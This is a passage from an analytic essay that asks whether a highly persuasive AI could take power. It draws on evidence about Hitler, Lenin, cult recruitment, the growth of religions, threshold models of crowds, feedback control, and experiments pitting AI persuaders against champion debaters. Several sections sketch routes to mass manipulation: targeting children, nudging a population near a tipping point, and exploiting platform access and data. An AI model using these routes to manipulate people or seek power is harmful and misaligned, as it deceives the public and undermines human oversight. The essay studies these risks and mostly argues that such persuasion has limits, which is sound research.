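Alexander also says that historians put Hitler's approval at 90 per cent even while he was fighting a war on two fronts. Any percentage is a guess, because nobody ran free opinion polls in Nazi Germany, where criticising Hitler could mean prison. Historians rely instead on reports by the regime's officials and by its underground opponents. Kershaw concludes from these reports that the great majority of Germans admired Hitler for almost a decade after 1933. But Alexandra Lohse's *Prevail until the Bitter End* finds that Germans' faith in Hitler himself was shaken for the first time in 1943, after the defeat at Stalingrad. Alexander is therefore right that Hitler was enormously popular, but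 probably wrong that he stayed as popular through the later years of the war.

Most of this popularity came after Hitler took power. In March 1933, with opponents already under arrest, more than half of voters still chose other parties. Kershaw attributes the later change partly to propaganda, which by then had almost no competition, and partly to falling unemployment and Germany standing up to other countries again. Many people who had not voted for Hitler already shared his hatred of Marxism and of the peace treaty. Goebbels could claim credit for the image of a leader above ordinary politics, but his audience had reasons of their own to like it.

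In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) looked for effects that outlasted the regime. They used surveys from 1996 and 2006, covering about 5,300 respondents of German ancestry in 264 towns and cities, and compared people by decade of birth. They classed respondents as committed antisemites if they answered 6 or 7 on a 7-point scale to all three questions asked only about Jews, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. The share of committed antisemites was 3.6 per cent among people born outside the 1930s and, after allowing for education and other differences, 5.8 percentage points higher among those born in the 1930s. Old age alone does not explain this, because the share among people born in the 1920s, who were older, was less than half that among people born in the 1930s.

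That comparison also fits the theory poorly, since people born in the 1920s had spent part of their youth under the Nazis too. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that many of the most fanatical young men died in the war. The raised share of committed antisemites among women born in the 1920s supports this explanation. As with radio, indoctrination had a larger lasting effect where prejudice was already common, in this case where antisemitic parties had done well between 1890 and 1912.

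The number of radio subscribers, cinema seats or party members in a town did not predict the extra antisemitism. Voigtländer and Voth therefore think that schools and the Hitler Youth were responsible. They could not test this directly, because every child went through both, leaving no comparison group. The same children also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation, which may have affected their views. The surveys measure only what remained after fifty years, so the original effect may have been much larger. Even so, producing that effect required control of every school and compulsory membership of a youth movement, and Hitler had neither when he was winning votes.

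### Whether the man mattered

If so much depended on circumstances, perhaps someone else would have done what Hitler did. On 8 November 1939, a time bomb killed eight people in the Munich beer hall where Hitler gave a speech every year. Georg Elser, a carpenter who wanted to stop the war, had spent weeks hollowing out a pillar at night to hide the bomb. Fog had prevented Hitler from flying back to Berlin, so he finished early to catch a train and left thirteen minutes before the explosion.

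The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken used narrow escapes like this to test whether leaders matter. In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), they collected 298 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. Countries where someone tries to kill the leader are unusual, so Jones and Olken compared successful attempts with failed ones. Once an attacker has fired a gun or set off a bomb, small accidents often decide whether the leader dies. After the killing of an autocrat, a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy than after a failed attempt. Killing a democratic leader had no such effect. The results for war were less clear, with some sign that assassinations made small conflicts worse.

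We can't infer from an average over dozens of countries what Germany would have done without Hitler in November 1939. He had named Hermann Göring as his successor two months earlier, and Göring had been less eager for war with Britain. The historian Saul Friedländer, whose work Craig discusses in The New York Review of Books, argues that the radical ideologies of the late nineteenth century, the industrial killing of the First World War and the growing control of modern bureaucracy helped make the Holocaust possible but were not enough to cause it. He thinks Hitler's own role and beliefs were essential. If he is right, millions of people may have died because of the fog over Munich.

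A leader can matter this much without having been able to plan his rise. Suppose a town draws lots to decide which of ten people will run its only factory. One would make ploughs and another would make guns, so the draw could change the town's future, but none of the ten could have arranged to win. Jones and Olken's comparison is about people who already hold office, so it supports the claim that Hitler's personality shaped what Germany did after 1933. It isn't evidence either way on whether he, or anyone cleverer, could have counted on becoming chancellor.

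### Lenin's smaller audience

Lenin's rise depended even less on persuading a whole population. In the elections to the Constituent Assembly, which began less than three weeks after he took power in 1917, his Bolshevik party won about a quarter of the vote. The Socialist Revolutionaries, whose support came mainly from peasants, won around 40 per cent. Lenin's government shut the assembly down by force in January 1918, after a single sitting. The Bolsheviks had far more support in Petrograd, Moscow and the nearby garrisons, where their promise of peace appealed to soldiers who did not want to return to the front. This support was enough for them to seize the capital, but they had to fight a civil war to win the rest of the country.

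Lenin was most persuasive inside his own party. When he returned to Russia in April 1917, several leading Bolsheviks were willing to give the new government conditional support, and within weeks he had turned the party against it. In October he persuaded the central committee to prepare an uprising, by ten votes to two. Leon Trotsky, who organised it, later wrote that it would not have happened if neither he nor Lenin had been in Petrograd. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that seizing an opportunity is not pure luck, and Lenin's career supports this. But he needed others to create the opportunity. The government kept fighting an unpopular war, and in August, while Lenin was hiding in Finland, General Lavr Kornilov sent troops towards the capital. The government asked the Bolsheviks for help and let their supporters have weapons.

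## How cults and religions win converts

Hitler and Lenin both had armed supporters before they took power, so it is hard to tell how much they achieved through persuasion. Most cults and young religions start with no weapons and little money, yet some have led people to give up their careers, their families and even their lives. People cite cults as evidence that a persuader can take control of someone's mind, and religions as evidence that a persuader can win over whole populations. Scott Alexander's ranking of leaders includes founders of both, placing L. Ron Hubbard below Hitler and Muhammad above him.

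### From first contact to full-time membership

Sociologists have studied few cults as closely as the Unification Church, which the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon founded in 1954. His followers, whom outsiders called Moonies, believed he was the Messiah and let him choose their spouses. In the 1970s, well-educated young Americans and Europeans gave up promising careers to sell flowers and hand out leaflets for him. Newspapers blamed this on brainwashing. Some parents paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and lock them up until they renounced the Church.

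Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, tested the brainwashing explanation in *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* (2011), she recalls taking about two years to get access to the Unification Church on her own terms, which included independent funding and a complete list of British members from which she could pick interviewees at random. She lived in the Church's centres for days or weeks at a time and followed more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979.

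If the workshops were irresistible, nearly everyone who attended would have joined. Barker, in *In God's Name*, describes weekends when guests had no contact with the outside world and could rarely talk among themselves without a member present. A member often accompanied them even to the bathroom. *Tuna-fishing Messiah* (Sexton, 1984), a review of Barker's book, adds that members smothered guests with affection and withheld important information about the Church. Among American members, 18 per cent admitted they had not realised until afterwards that they were joining Moon's church.

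Accounts of the results differ slightly, but they all show most guests leaving.

| Stage | Out of 1,000 workshop guests |
|---|---|
| Attended a workshop | 1,000 |
| Joined for more than a week | 80 to 100 |
| Were still full-time members two years later | About 40 |

These guests were already unusually interested. Many other people visited one of the Church's centres but never went to a workshop. *Notes on Brainwashing & 'Cults'*, a collection of research, quotes Barker's estimate that at least 999 out of every 1,000 people who visited a centre in 1979 had resisted the Church by the mid-1980s. The Church's success rate must have been even lower among all the people its members approached in the street.

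The psychiatrist Marc Galanter found much the same in the United States. In *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), he followed 104 potential recruits through a 21-day series of workshops. After the first two days 71 per cent dropped out, and only 9 per cent eventually joined. Those who joined believed the Church's teachings no more strongly than those who dropped out late, and felt no closer to the group, but they had weaker ties to people outside it. This comparison involves only about nine joiners and 21 late dropouts.

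Barker also compared joiners with guests who did not join and with similar people who had no connection to the Church. The joiners were often idealistic, middle-class young people looking for a religious answer to the world's problems, and they were not especially weak or suggestible. According to Sexton, when Barker asked what ideal they had held when they met the Church, the answer that most set joiners apart was that they had wanted "something" but did not know what.

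High turnover kept the Church small. *The Unification Church* (Barker, 2018) estimates that the Church probably never had more than a few thousand members in the West during the late 1970s and 1980s. Steven Hassan, a former member who became a prominent critic of cults, recalled that each member was supposed to recruit one person a month. If everyone had met that target and nobody had left, 100 members would have become about 400,000 within a year. Hassan recruited two people in his first three months.

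### What remains of the brainwashing account

The word "brainwashing" entered English in the early 1950s through Edward Hunter, a journalist and CIA employee who translated it from Chinese. Hunter claimed that communist interrogators could turn a prisoner into a "human robot". But *Conversion and "Brainwashing" in New Religious Movements* (Anthony and Robbins, 2004) cites a 1956 review of American prisoners in the Korean War, which found that those who really adopted their captors' ideas had been somewhat sympathetic to begin with. The psychologist Edgar Schein and the psychiatrist Robert Lifton carried out the classic studies of Chinese methods. According to Richardson's *A critique of brainwashing claims*, Schein and Lifton found that these methods generally produced little more than outward compliance, even with imprisonment.

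Barker's figures further weakened the brainwashing account. Nine in ten guests had resisted the workshop, and most of those who joined left within two years without a deprogrammer's help. Barker's (1986) survey of the field, *Religious Movements*, adds that supporters of the brainwashing account had rarely studied current members and relied mainly on former members, especially deprogrammed ones. Deprogrammed members condemned their old groups much more harshly than people who had left on their own.

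Even so, the weekend had a large effect on the 4 per cent of guests who went on to two years of full-time service. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki (2005) also argues that groups use brainwashing on existing members rather than recruits, to turn some of them into "deployable agents" who obey even when nobody is watching. In this theory, the group strips away a member's old identity through repeated confession, while alternating harshness with affection. The member comes to depend on the group for beliefs and comfort, and finally feels reborn. By then, leaving has become almost unthinkable. Zablocki proposes measuring this reluctance by the size of the bribe needed to make the member leave, so someone who would leave for $1,000 is much less trapped than someone who would refuse anything under $1 million.

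Barker's dropout figures do not refute this theory, because they cover everyone who joined and cannot show what happened to a small, devoted core. Zablocki also expects groups to use brainwashing only when it takes fewer resources than the supervision it replaces. An AI could reduce the resources needed for brainwashing by hearing thousands of confessions at once. But it could also make supervision easier, and a ruler who can watch everyone has less need for followers who obey when no one is watching.

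Barker has described a case much closer to Zablocki's account. A woman she calls Amy joined yoga classes run by a group that also did relief work, and eventually moved in with the group. It cut her off from her family and separated members who became close friends. At a remote training centre in South America, she went without food and sleep, and a trainer sexually abused her. She later took part in an attempted hijacking. Kent and Lindquist (2020), in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*, quote Barker's conclusion about a convicted terrorist groomed as a suicide bomber, that social pressures had controlled her mind to "an almost irresistible and irreversible degree".

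Amy's guru had almost certainly never heard of her, so he cannot have personally persuaded her to do what she did. Her isolation probably mattered more. Barker compares it to the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people often agreed with a group's plainly wrong answer about the length of some lines, but were far more likely to answer correctly if one other person did. The worst case, Jonestown, also depended on isolation. More than 900 followers of the American preacher Jim Jones died in 1978 at this settlement in the jungle of Guyana. Nearly 300 of them were under 17, and some adults were shot dead while trying to escape, so persuasion explains only some of the deaths.

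An AI that talks to people in their homes has none of this control over whom they meet. It might encourage them to drop their friends, but most would still hear other views at work, at school and from their families. Extreme control of a few people is possible, but the known methods need a willing recruit and a closed setting, conditions that don't hold for most of humanity.

### Forty per cent a decade

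Religions have won far more people than any cult, and one explanation of how they did it also began with research on the Unification Church. In the early 1960s the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark studied Moon's first small group of American followers. They noticed that people tended to join once their ties to members became stronger than their ties to outsiders, which fits what Galanter found later. In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), Stark argued that early Christianity spread the same way, among relatives, friends and neighbours.

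Stark assumed that there were 1,000 Christians in AD 40 and that their number grew by 40 per cent a decade. After *t* years there would be 1,000 × 1.4^(*t*/10) Christians. He put the population of the Roman Empire at 60 million.

| Year (AD) | Christians | Share of the empire |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1,000 | 0.002 per cent |
| 100 | 7,500 | 0.01 per cent |
| 200 | 218,000 | 0.4 per cent |
| 250 | 1.2 million | 2 per cent |
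| 300 | 6.3 million | 10.5 per cent |
| 350 | 33.9 million | 56.5 per cent |

Growth of 40 per cent a decade is only about 3.4 per cent a year. A congregation of 30 people could keep up with it through a net gain of one member a year. The movement could grow at this rate without mass conversions, and for more than a century it would have been too small for most Romans to notice.

The table's figures are calculated, though, because no ancient census counted Christians. Stark chose his growth rate partly because it led to a total for the year 300 that historians already thought plausible, so the match does not confirm the model. Small changes in the rate also make a large difference over 26 decades. At 30 per cent a decade, there would have been only 0.9 million Christians in 300, and at 50 per cent, 38 million. If the movement had started with 5,000 people, growth of about 32 per cent a decade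 would have reached Stark's total.

Real growth was probably uneven too, with setbacks during persecutions and large differences between regions. The historian Keith Hopkins found Stark's curve useful, but stressed that the numbers were very uncertain and that it is hard to say who counted as a Christian. Someone who attended a few meetings might be included in one estimate but not another.

Stark supported his rate by noting that the Mormons had grown by an average of 43 per cent a decade over the previous century. But Mormon membership rose by less than 20 per cent between 2010 and 2020. A movement can grow quickly for generations and then slow down, perhaps because it has already reached the people most open to it. Christianity is also an example selected for its success, since many other sects of the Roman world grew for a time and then disappeared.

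### Rulers, conquest and children

Nearly three-quarters of Stark's 34 million Christians would have joined after 312, when the emperor Constantine began to support the Church. He gave it money and freed its clergy from costly public duties. In 380 Theodosius I made Christianity the official religion, and he later banned pagan sacrifice. Stark thought Constantine was responding to a movement that was already growing fast. This may be true, but Stark's curve assumes a constant growth rate, so it can't show whether growth would have continued without imperial support. On his figures, conversion through friends and families could have brought in about 9 million Christians by 312, less than a sixth of the empire's population.

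Christianity also grew through births. Stark argued that Christians had more surviving children than their neighbours, partly because they opposed abortion and infanticide. If births had exceeded deaths by 1 per cent of the Christian population each year, the community would have grown about thirteenfold between AD 40 and 300 without any converts. On Stark's curve, it grew 6,300-fold, so most of the early growth must have come from conversion.

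Conquest played a larger part in early Islam. Muhammad began preaching in Mecca in about 610, and Muslim tradition names his wife Khadija, his cousin Ali and his friend Abu Bakr among the first believers. After twelve years his following was still small, and in 622 he and his followers moved to Medina, where he became a political and military leader as well as a religious one. By his death in 632, alliances, warfare and conversion had brought most of Arabia under his authority. Within another twenty years his successors had conquered Syria, Iraq, Egypt and most of Iran.

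The people of these countries converted to Islam gradually. They could generally keep their religion if they paid a special tax. The historian Richard Bulliet estimated the pace of conversion in Iran from biographical dictionaries, looking for the generation in which a family first used Muslim names. His figures suggest that only about a tenth of Iranians were Muslims a century after the conquest, and that Muslims became the majority in the ninth or tenth century. The dictionaries mostly covered prominent urban families, so villages may have converted at a different pace. Converts had many possible motives, including conviction, marriage, lower taxes and better careers. In what is now Indonesia, Islam spread mainly through trade and the conversion of local rulers, without a foreign conquest.

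Once a religion has a majority, it can grow or hold steady without persuading many adults, because parents pass it on to their children. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that an AI could likewise target children if adults proved too hard to manipulate. The Unification Church's experience suggests that this would be unreliable, since Barker found that the vast majority of the first group of children born to its members had left. Religion Watch's *Steeper costs in exiting new religious movements for second-generation* reports that interviewees born into new religious movements found leaving harder than their parents' generation had, because it could mean breaking with their families, and many put it off. Children in a small sect grow up surrounded by people who think differently, without the support that an established religion gets from schools, neighbours and sometimes the law.

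### Weak persuasion with enough time

The cult figures are strong evidence against the idea that people chosen at random could be controlled. An AI ten times as good as the Unification Church at turning workshop guests into lasting members would still keep only 40 per cent of them after two years, and those guests had volunteered to spend a weekend listening. People who never agreed to come would be harder to win over.

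Early Christianity better supports the view that an AI could succeed, because it suggests that a movement can become enormous even if each believer rarely converts anyone. Growing at 40 per cent a decade, 1,000 followers would become 4 billion, about half of humanity, in around 450 years, or in 45 years at 40 per cent a year. An AI could be patient and help every follower recruit. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* adds that it would be much easier to convert people to "a god that actually responds to prayers". But these calculations assume that the growth rate never falls, and every movement eventually runs short of willing people.

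The followers also have to stay loyal to the founder's purpose. Christians disagreed so deeply about the nature of Christ that Constantine called a council of bishops in 325 to settle the question, but the dispute continued for decades. Muslims fought a civil war over who should lead them within 25 years of Muhammad's death. Both religions kept growing, but their founders were no longer there to direct their followers.

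## Whether an unpredictable society can be steered

Unlike the human founder of a religion, an AI could keep guiding its movement for as long as it ran. But people would still copy, provoke and surprise one another, and some researchers think this makes the outcome unpredictable, however clever the observer is.

### The same songs, different hits

Historians cannot rerun the twentieth century to see whether it would turn out differently. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) compared several versions of the same small music market. Its website, Music Lab, let 14,341 people, mostly teenagers, listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. A fifth of them saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the others at random among eight "worlds", where they also saw how often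 earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world.

The worlds produced different hits. One song, "Lockdown" by 52metro, came 26th among the people who chose independently, but came first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still had some effect. The songs that independent listeners liked best rarely did badly, and the ones they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. In a second experiment, the website listed the songs in order of popularity instead of arranging them at random. The hits became bigger and the differences between worlds grew.

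Salganik and colleagues conclude that there are limits to predicting a hit "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". This applies to someone who has to predict the result before the first download and then leave the market alone. Someone who can interfere can influence the result. In a later experiment with 12,207 people, two of the three researchers reversed the popularity rankings partway through, so that unpopular songs appeared to be hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered, and people downloaded fewer songs overall.

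People exploited this kind of copying long before the internet. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* cites claques (groups hired to applaud or heckle in theatres) and sellers' accomplices who push up auction prices with fake bids.

### Forecasting what spreads

Sharing on a real social network is also hard to predict. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to forecast how many times Twitter users would repost a link. Using 852 million tweets from February 2015, they trained their models on the first three weeks and tested them on the last. They measured success by R², the share of variation in outcomes that a model explains. A perfect forecast scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0.

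Their best model scored 0.48. Nearly all of that came from the average number of reposts that the same user's earlier links had received. Information about the link's content scored below 0.05 on its own and added almost nothing to the other information.

To find out whether better data would help, Martin and colleagues simulated a network of 7 million users in which they knew exactly how infectious each link was. They started each cascade, or chain of reposts, 1,000 times from the same user with the same link, and chance alone made the results differ. If all links were equally infectious, a forecaster with perfect knowledge would score 0.93. If infectiousness varied by 15 per cent around its average, the best possible score fell to 0.60, probably because the more infectious links produced larger and more erratic cascades. Small errors in the forecaster's knowledge also lowered the score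 a lot.

The simulation is better evidence of a limit than the Twitter data. The 2016 models had data on a link's website, subject and past success, but no measure of whether a joke was funny. A modern language model might extract much more information from the content. The simulated limit would remain, although real people do not share links exactly as the simulated users did.

Forecasts improve once a cascade has begun. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014) predicts whether a cascade that has reached a certain size will outgrow the typical cascade that gets that far, and its method did much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Martin and colleagues call this kind of forecasting "peeking". They accept that it lets marketers adjust a campaign while it is running, but note that it doesn't tell anyone how to create a success. A persuader might not need to know that, because it could release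 many messages and promote the ones that start to spread, which is the portfolio argument on a small scale.

### One person in a hundred

Some crowds are even more sensitive to small differences than a pop chart. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter proposed a threshold model, in which each person joins a collective action once enough others have joined. Suppose 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window. The person with a threshold of 1 then joins in, which brings in the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

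If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, someone still breaks the first window, but nobody joins in because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters.

An observer could hardly tell these crowds apart beforehand, because their average thresholds are 49.5 and 49.51. Granovetter noted that newspapers would probably report a mob of radicals in the first afterwards, and a lone troublemaker among respectable citizens in the second.

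The same sensitivity that makes these crowds hard for an observer to predict would let someone who knew every threshold control both. They could start a riot in the quiet crowd by hiring one agitator, because he and the window-breaker would make two rioters, and the two people with a threshold of 2 would then join. They could prevent the riot in the other crowd by persuading the person with a threshold of 1 to go home.

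In a large population, a persuader might not need to know each person's threshold. Suppose thresholds for joining a protest follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, and the average person joins once 25 per cent of the population has. The protest then stops at about 4 per cent of the population. If a persuader lowered everyone's threshold by 0.4 percentage points, nearly the whole country would join. This shift, about 0.03 standard deviations, is much smaller than the effects that AI conversations have had on political opinions, though making people willing to face the police is probably harder than changing their opinions. But if the average threshold were 40 per cent, the same shift would have almost no effect.

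The persuader would therefore need to know how close the country was to the tipping point. To estimate the average threshold to within 0.4 points, it would need truthful survey answers from about 3,500 people.

Under a repressive government, people who hate the regime may praise it in public to protect themselves, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. Each of them sees the others' apparent loyalty and concludes that protest would be hopeless. The regime may be close to collapse without its rulers, its opponents or foreign experts knowing. Kuran used this to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 were such a surprise. A few months after the Berlin Wall fell, pollsters asked East Germans whether they had expected a peaceful revolution a year earlier, and 76 per cent said it had taken them completely by surprise.

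An AI that talked privately with millions of people might hear what they hide from pollsters. But people who suspected it was reporting on them would have a reason to lie to it too. Many people also don't know their own thresholds, because they have never had to decide whether to protest in front of soldiers.

### Steering without a forecast

A persuader who can keep intervening needs much less foresight than one who has to get everything right at the start. This is the idea behind feedback control, which steers a system by repeatedly measuring its state and correcting course. A thermostat, for example, needs no weather forecast because it turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough.

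Suppose that random currents push a ship about 1 km off course every hour. If the captain sets a course and goes to sleep, the pushes partly cancel out, but after 100 hours the ship will typically be about 10 km off course (√100 = 10). If she checks the ship's position and corrects the course every hour, it will typically be only about 1 km off, even though she can predict the currents no better than before. But if her instruments typically misread the position by 2 km, the ship will typically be about 2.2 km off (√(1² + 2²)).

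Feedback can even control a chaotic system, in which tiny differences grow until they ruin any long-range forecast. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd used a formula in which each number *x* determines the next one, *rx*(1 − *x*). When *r* is about 3.78, the numbers jump between 0 and 1 without settling. An error in the starting number grows by about half at every step, so even an error of one part in a billion makes forecasts useless after about 50 steps.

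The researchers let the numbers run freely for 50 steps, then switched on a controller that changed *r* very slightly whenever *x* came close to a target of about 0.74. The numbers stayed near the target for the next 100 steps. To keep them within a given range, the controller had to measure *x* to within about two-thirds of that range, which is far less precision than a long forecast needs. When they switched the controller off, the chaos returned immediately.

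The controller could hold *x* at the target with such small changes only because the target was already an unstable balance point of the formula, and it had to wait for *x* to come close to that point. If societies behave similarly, a persuader with limited power might be able to keep a country in a state it sometimes reaches by itself, but not in whatever state the persuader liked.

Learning from feedback also takes time, and Hitler's 1923 coup collapsed within a day. The deaths it caused could not be undone. A persuader could practise on small decisions and learn from its mistakes, but some steps towards power, such as openly defying the army, are hard to reverse. It would also need a reliable measure of progress. Hitler's party won less than 3% of the vote in 1928, which would have suggested failure, yet it was the largest party in parliament four years later.

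### Enough responses and enough information

Someone who checks constantly may still fail because they lack a suitable response. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby described this problem as a game. An opponent makes a move, called a disturbance. The other player, the regulator, sees it and chooses a response, and the two choices together determine the outcome. The regulator wants the same outcome every time.

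Ashby proved that the number of different outcomes cannot be smaller than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. He called this the law of requisite variety. It becomes a subtraction if we count in bits, where one bit is a choice between two options, two bits a choice among four, and three bits a choice among eight:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

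For example, if there are eight possible disturbances (3 bits) and the regulator has two responses (1 bit), at least four outcomes (2 bits) remain possible. To get the same outcome every time, the regulator would need at least eight responses, and even eight might not be enough if they were the wrong ones.

The law assumes that if the regulator always gave the same response, every disturbance would lead to a different outcome. In practice, many disturbances make no difference. *The Law of Requisite Variety* allows for this "buffering" by subtracting another term from the right-hand side. If the eight disturbances came in pairs with identical effects, four responses might be enough.

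The regulator also has to find out what is happening. In one of Ashby's exercises, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can vary its manoeuvres by a million bits a day. His ten signallers can each send him 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. That gives him 576,000 bits a day about an enemy whose manoeuvres can vary by 10 million. He can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day. A higher IQ would not solve this problem, and would help him less than having more signallers.

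Nobody has counted the disturbances in a real country, so applying the law to a society is usually only an analogy. But Ashby did apply it to Hitler. He argued that Hitler, as a regulator, amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", although people commonly said that his control over Germany was total. Ashby added that this claim would have to be tested in the future.

Ashby's figure seems too low if we count loyal officials, who dealt with countless problems that Hitler never heard about. It is more convincing as a reminder that they, not Hitler, did most of the controlling. A ruler can also ignore most of what people do if he only wants to remain in office or start a war. An AI could have an advantage over a human dictator because a million copies of it would provide something like a million man-power, as long as they all kept to the same goal.

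Touchette and Lloyd proved in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it remove at most one more bit of uncertainty from the system than it could without observing it.

In the simplest example, a switch is at either 0 or 1, and the controller can flip it or leave it alone. If both positions are equally likely and the controller cannot see the switch, nothing it does makes the final position more certain. If the controller can see the switch, it can always set it to 0, using one bit of information to remove one bit of uncertainty. If its sensor is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the switch ends up in the wrong position equally often, and the controller removes only about half a bit of uncertainty.

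Some actions reduce uncertainty without any measurement. If the controller could force the switch to 0, it would not need to measure the switch's position first. Political force can work the same way. Police can use a curfew to empty the streets without knowing what each person had planned to do that evening. A persuader who can't use force usually has to know what people currently think, because an argument that wins over one listener may annoy another.

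This comparison is also an analogy, because Touchette and Lloyd studied one controller acting on one system and left systems with many interacting parts to future work. But greater intelligence would not overcome such limits where they apply. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) derives limits on feedback that hold for any controller that cannot see the future, including one that uses machine learning.

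### Chaos as a limit on superintelligence

Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson of AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, argue that chaos limits what even an arbitrarily intelligent AI could do. Weather simulations, for example, become useless after about ten days, and better measurements help little because errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, each thousandfold improvement in precision extends the forecast by only ten days. Perfect measurement is impossible because quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms.

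Heninger and Johnson then apply this to people. Individual neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically, so some human behaviour may be impossible to predict. If an AI cannot predict how someone will respond to a message, it will have more trouble manipulating that person, especially over a long period. But they say that nobody yet knows whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic, and that the overall statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its details are not.

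In mass persuasion, a campaigner doesn't need to know how a particular voter will react if she knows that about 3 per cent of voters will change their minds. Random differences between individuals tend to cancel out in a large group, unless people copy one another, as in the Music Lab experiment, or the result depends on one person, such as President Hindenburg in January 1933.

Readers who replied to Heninger and Johnson mostly objected that an AI could intervene as well as predict. People cope with the weather by building houses as well as forecasting it. A good pinball player can't predict where the ball will be in a minute, but keeps it in the parts of the table where the flippers can control it. One reader went further and described chaotic systems as "steerable", because a tiny push at the right moment can have an enormous effect.

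The reply is right that control may need only short-range prediction, as the experiment with the chaotic formula shows. But nothing in that experiment opposed the controller. Another reader pointed out that in a society, other people make corrections too. If they react faster than the AI, they can cancel its small pushes before the effects grow, even if they are much less intelligent. They can also make themselves unpredictable on purpose, as a guard does by rolling dice to choose each patrol route. The AI would then have to keep intervening, and every intervention would give its opponents another chance to notice it.

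### What a persuader would run short of

More intelligence would help a persuader only if it lacked intelligence. In Granovetter's crowd, the scarce resource is data, because almost anyone with the list of thresholds could start or stop the riot. An intelligent AI could partly make up for missing data by drawing better conclusions from indirect signs, such as jokes about the government or a sudden rise in people moving their savings abroad, but it could not extract information that the signs did not contain.

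The people who ran the Music Lab website could change which songs won simply by changing the numbers on the screen, which took no special insight into music. A record company without that access could not have predicted the winner in a particular world, even if it knew everything about the songs and the listeners. Companies that run social networks and chatbots have a similar kind of access, because they choose what their users see, and they also collect much of the data that a persuader would want. An AI that these companies relied on to make such choices would start with both the access and the data. An equally intelligent AI without that position would first have to persuade someone to give it access.

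Hitler's appointment as chancellor also depended on access, since Papen had the president's trust and Schleicher, the cleverer schemer, had lost it.

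## How AI persuaders perform in experiments

An AI that chose what millions of people saw would still have to change their minds. Researchers have tested how well AI systems do this by having them talk to tens of thousands of people about politics and charity. Because participants were paid, the experiments can't show whether anyone would choose to listen, but they do show how much an AI sways people who are listening and whether a skilled human could sway them as much.

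### Debaters and canvassers against AI

For *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited the champion debaters mentioned earlier and three other groups of human persuaders. In three of their four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The website matched each participant at random with an AI or a human persuader, without revealing which. A control group chatted with an AI about something other than politics. The four experiments produced 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

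The weakest human persuaders were ordinary online workers. A second group consisted of the top performers in a four-round persuasion tournament among 1,154 such workers. The professional canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose which proposals everyone would argue about and did about eight hours of paid research.

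| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tournament performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Champion debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved people by 13 to 14 points, about one and a half times as far as the debaters. Forty-three of the debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see which of their own conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims, but they persuaded people by only 1.0 point more than before, which could easily be chance.

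An average could hide one exceptionally persuasive human, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's effect separately. The best estimate was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's. Because each person had at most a couple of dozen conversations, the researchers pulled the individual estimates towards the group average. This adjustment could also hide an unusual talent, but without it, only three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, and chance alone could produce more than three.

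The people within each group also differed very little, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The tournament selected roughly the best tenth of its competitors, who then did 2.5 points better than ordinary workers, though their extra practice and higher pay may explain some of that difference. If a few people have an extraordinary gift for persuasion, it did not show up in short text conversations with strangers. This is weak evidence against a gift like Hitler's, because his depended on a voice and a crowd.

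In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, people gave 21.3 pence more after talking to the AI and 6.6 pence more after talking to a canvasser. The AI was about three times as effective, though the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Typing probably also put the canvassers at a disadvantage, since they are used to talking to people in person.

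### Speed or intelligence

The AI systems wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly. The debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. To test how much speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed some of the AI systems to 92 seconds per message and held them to about 55 words. These systems tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

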